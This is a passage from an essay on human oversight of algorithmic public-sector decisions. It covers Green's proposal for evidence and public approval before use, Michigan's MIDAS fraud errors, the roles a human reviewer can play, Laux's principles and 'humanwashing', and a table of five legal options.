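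Green's claim that people can't provide effective oversight now looks too strong as a general rule, because the child-welfare trial and the Swedish screening trial later reported good results. The claim about legitimacy rests mainly on examples, which show how one court reasoned but not how many agencies would have dropped a system if they couldn't promise oversight. Some agencies might have used the system without any oversight.

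### Evidence and approval before use

Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions to justify it in a written report, and then win approval from the public or an elected body. Green doesn't want to let algorithms run without humans.

The report would first establish whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, because greater accuracy would not make the surveillance just. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Working out whether a payment was back wages needs little discretion, so a well-tested algorithm could do most of it. Deciding whether to penalise someone who hid income from a violent partner needs a lot, so people should decide without the algorithm unless rigorous research shows that it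 helps them. An untrustworthy algorithm should not be used for that decision.

If people are going to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, followed by experiments with the professionals who would do the work. The agency would keep monitoring those professionals after it adopts the algorithm.

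Green's example for the approval stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the proposal at a public meeting and then approves or rejects it. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded.

Public approval is the weaker half of the proposal, because voters who will never claim benefits may support software meant to catch benefit cheats, while its mistakes harm claimants. Publication might still help claimants. The cabinet proposal for Robodebt never mentioned income averaging. If the government had published a description of the method, welfare lawyers could have objected before the first debt notice was sent.

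### What a person adds besides accuracy

Michigan's unemployment agency provides some of the best evidence for keeping a person involved. Its MIDAS software accused people of fraud without human review. It sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they didn't monitor, and if they failed to respond, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in a law review article also called *Humans in the Loop*, report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

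This wasn't an experiment, and staff may have reviewed a different mix of cases. A process that is wrong 44% of the time is also terrible. But the figures are a reason not to assume that an agency will be more careful once it no longer needs a reviewer.

A person can also allow for circumstances that are not built into a system. A medical tool might estimate the risk of an operation by assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can adjust the estimate. People affected by a decision may also want someone who can explain it and hear their objections. Some European legal scholars argue that leaving an important decision to a machine treats the person affected as an object.

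If the overseer rarely improves accuracy, however, the argument from error correction mostly fails. An overseer who corrects 30 mistakes and makes 30 new ones changes who is harmed but not the number of mistakes. Rare emergencies may be an exception. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided, against orders, that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. His decision may have prevented a nuclear war, even though one such decision would barely affect an overseer's average accuracy. But a single success doesn't show how often other overseers would choose correctly.

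The need to consider individual circumstances still partly justifies human oversight, because accuracy figures may not reflect what the overseer contributes. If the council measures only whether claimants under-reported their income, it will record an officer's justified leniency as a mistake. But officers can exercise such leniency only if they know the circumstances and are allowed to act on them. Green also cites experiments in which people who saw risk scores gave more weight to risk and less to everything else.

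The strongest reason to keep human oversight is that it gives people someone to appeal to. An appeal officer doesn't have to spot errors among hundreds of routine files, because the claimant brings evidence, such as a payslip, and explains what went wrong. Green objects that this help comes after the harm, and that many people don't know how to ask for it or can't afford to. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but they are still useful.

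Whether the argument from respect holds depends on what respect requires. If any human decision is more respectful than a machine's, the overseer's accuracy is irrelevant, but it's hard to see how a doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds shows the patient respect. Crootof and colleagues find it more plausible that respect comes from what the person does, such as considering the individual's situation or letting them contest the decision. An overseer with average accuracy can do that unless they are rushed or powerless. The seasonal worker might still prefer an accurate machine to a considerate officer who mistakenly stops their rent money.

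These remaining reasons mostly support providing a person the claimant can reach, and give much less support to having an officer who clicks "confirm" but has no contact with the claimant.

### What is the human for?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that a law requiring a human should specify that person's role. They identify nine possibilities: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting dignity, bearing responsibility, serving as proof that somebody has done something, slowing the process down, keeping a job that would otherwise disappear, and helping people use the system.

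These roles need different designs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand how the system reached it, but doesn't necessarily need the power to change it. Someone whose only function is to absorb liability needs neither understanding nor power. One advantage of making a company state the person's role is that it would be reluctant to write down this last one.

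A law can also require human oversight and then make it nearly impossible to carry out. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids. The company behind it insists that its score doesn't replace a doctor's judgment. But doctors who prescribe to a patient with a high score risk prosecution for overprescribing, so they have a strong reason to follow the score even when they are sure it's wrong.

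Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has a related problem. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which means both correcting errors and protecting dignity, but it doesn't say which comes first when an overseer lacks time for both. Crootof and colleagues also criticised the 2021 draft because under it, organisations using AI didn't have to train overseers or give them authority. Article 26 of the final Act requires both.

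They point to American railway rules as a better model. These rules require the designers of some train-control systems to allow for operators' imperfect memory and limited capacity to process information, and to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. Such detailed rules are expensive. They are also easier to write when the goal is to prevent crashes than when it is to protect a claimant's dignity, because nobody has an equally clear test for whether an overseer has done that.

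### Distrust and "humanwashing"

Johann Laux, who devised the gate-and-switch test with Baum, proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections and independent courts exist partly because officials may abuse their power, and these checks give citizens a reason to trust the government.

Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI. Organisations should justify their arrangements, rotate outside auditors, make some decisions collectively, limit each institution's powers, let people challenge failures, and publish how oversight works and performs. Rotation, for example, reduces an auditor's temptation to go easy on a developer to keep its business. But a new auditor knows less about the system, so the principles can conflict.

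Details such as the number of reviewers affect how well oversight works. The AI Act requires two people to verify a facial recognition match, but Laux notes that two are too few to pool their judgments effectively and suggests adding a third if the aim is greater competence. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. The gain shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, and the third reviewer costs as much as the first.

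Laux supports Green's call for evidence but cautions that a test may give a false impression of certainty. An agency can count wrongly stopped payments, but people disagree about what counts as fair treatment. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux said that an employer can hand an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and tick a box for "instructed", but would have to test the overseer to learn whether the instructions worked. Laux also said that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the oversight is ineffective.

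Wilson and colleagues call the exploitation of such trust "humanwashing", which uses phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing its drawbacks. The law can encourage this, because an organisation that reports human involvement may escape the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would also have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

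They suggest asking whether the human helps train the system or checks its decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether any evidence supports that. They consider the label probable humanwashing if the human takes part in decisions with no evident effect. This test is useful for judging advertising, but harsh on a small office that has never measured its overseers' effect. Missing evidence makes a claim of safety unjustified, but it doesn't prove that the overseer is useless or that anyone meant to mislead.

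### Five options for the law

| Option | What it would mean for the council | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the mandate | An officer must review each flag | False reassurance if the officer catches few errors |
| Require proof of effectiveness | The council must show that its officers catch errors before it uses the software | Slow, expensive testing |
| Place liability on providers and deployers | The software company or the council must compensate people harmed by errors | Victims have to prove their case after the harm |
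| Ban some uses | The council may not score claimants for fraud | Loss of any benefit from the software |
| Allow full automation with appeal | The software stops payments and an officer hears complaints | People who don't appeal get no protection |

Many governments are choosing to require human oversight. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports that Malaysia has proposed a right to have decisions reviewed by a qualified person with the authority to overrule the system. In Vietnam, an AI law that took effect in March 2026 forbids obstructing or disabling the mechanisms by which humans control AI. The forum suggests that letting overseers' judgment deteriorate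 might break this law, though a court could read the ban more narrowly. Stronger wording helps, but it doesn't require anyone to count the errors that overseers miss.

Requiring proof would fix that, but it would take a lot of work. If the council's officers catch 60% of errors, measuring that rate to within five percentage points would require about 370 known errors. If 5% of the test files contained one, to keep errors realistically rare, officers would have to check 7,400 files, which takes 740 hours at six minutes each. The council might have to repeat the test after a major software update. Councils using the same software could share some of the work, but their results would apply to each other only if their officers had similar caseloads and evidence. This much work seems justified when the overseer is the main reason for allowing a risky system, but excessive for a tool that sorts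 letters.

Liability would give companies a financial reason to test without the law prescribing how. *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024) proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, and warns that contracts limiting liability can distance AI companies from the harm they cause. Deployers would also need to bear some liability. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a provider can put the payslip on the screen, but only the council can stop giving one officer 400 files a day.

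The EU has moved away from this option. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that no successor is planned. It argues that until the AI Act's oversight duties apply in late 2027, contracts, if anything, will determine whether human oversight is real. But the seasonal worker is not a party to the contract between the council and its software supplier.

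A ban makes sense for uses that would be unacceptable even if the overseer caught every error. It is harder to defend when the only objection is that the software makes mistakes, because the people who replace it will make mistakes too. Banning the child-welfare tool that Grimon and Mills studied would have meant giving up a 21% reduction in hospital admissions for injuries.

Full automation at least makes it clear that no one reviews the decisions, and it may be reasonable for small decisions that are easy to reverse. But it is dangerous for rent money. If the software wrongly stops 20 payments and a quarter of those claimants appeal and win, 15 people still lose their money. The council could keep paying until the appeal deadline had passed and any appeal was over. That would protect people who appeal from losing their rent money while they wait, but someone who never opened the letter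 about the decision would still lose theirs after the deadline.
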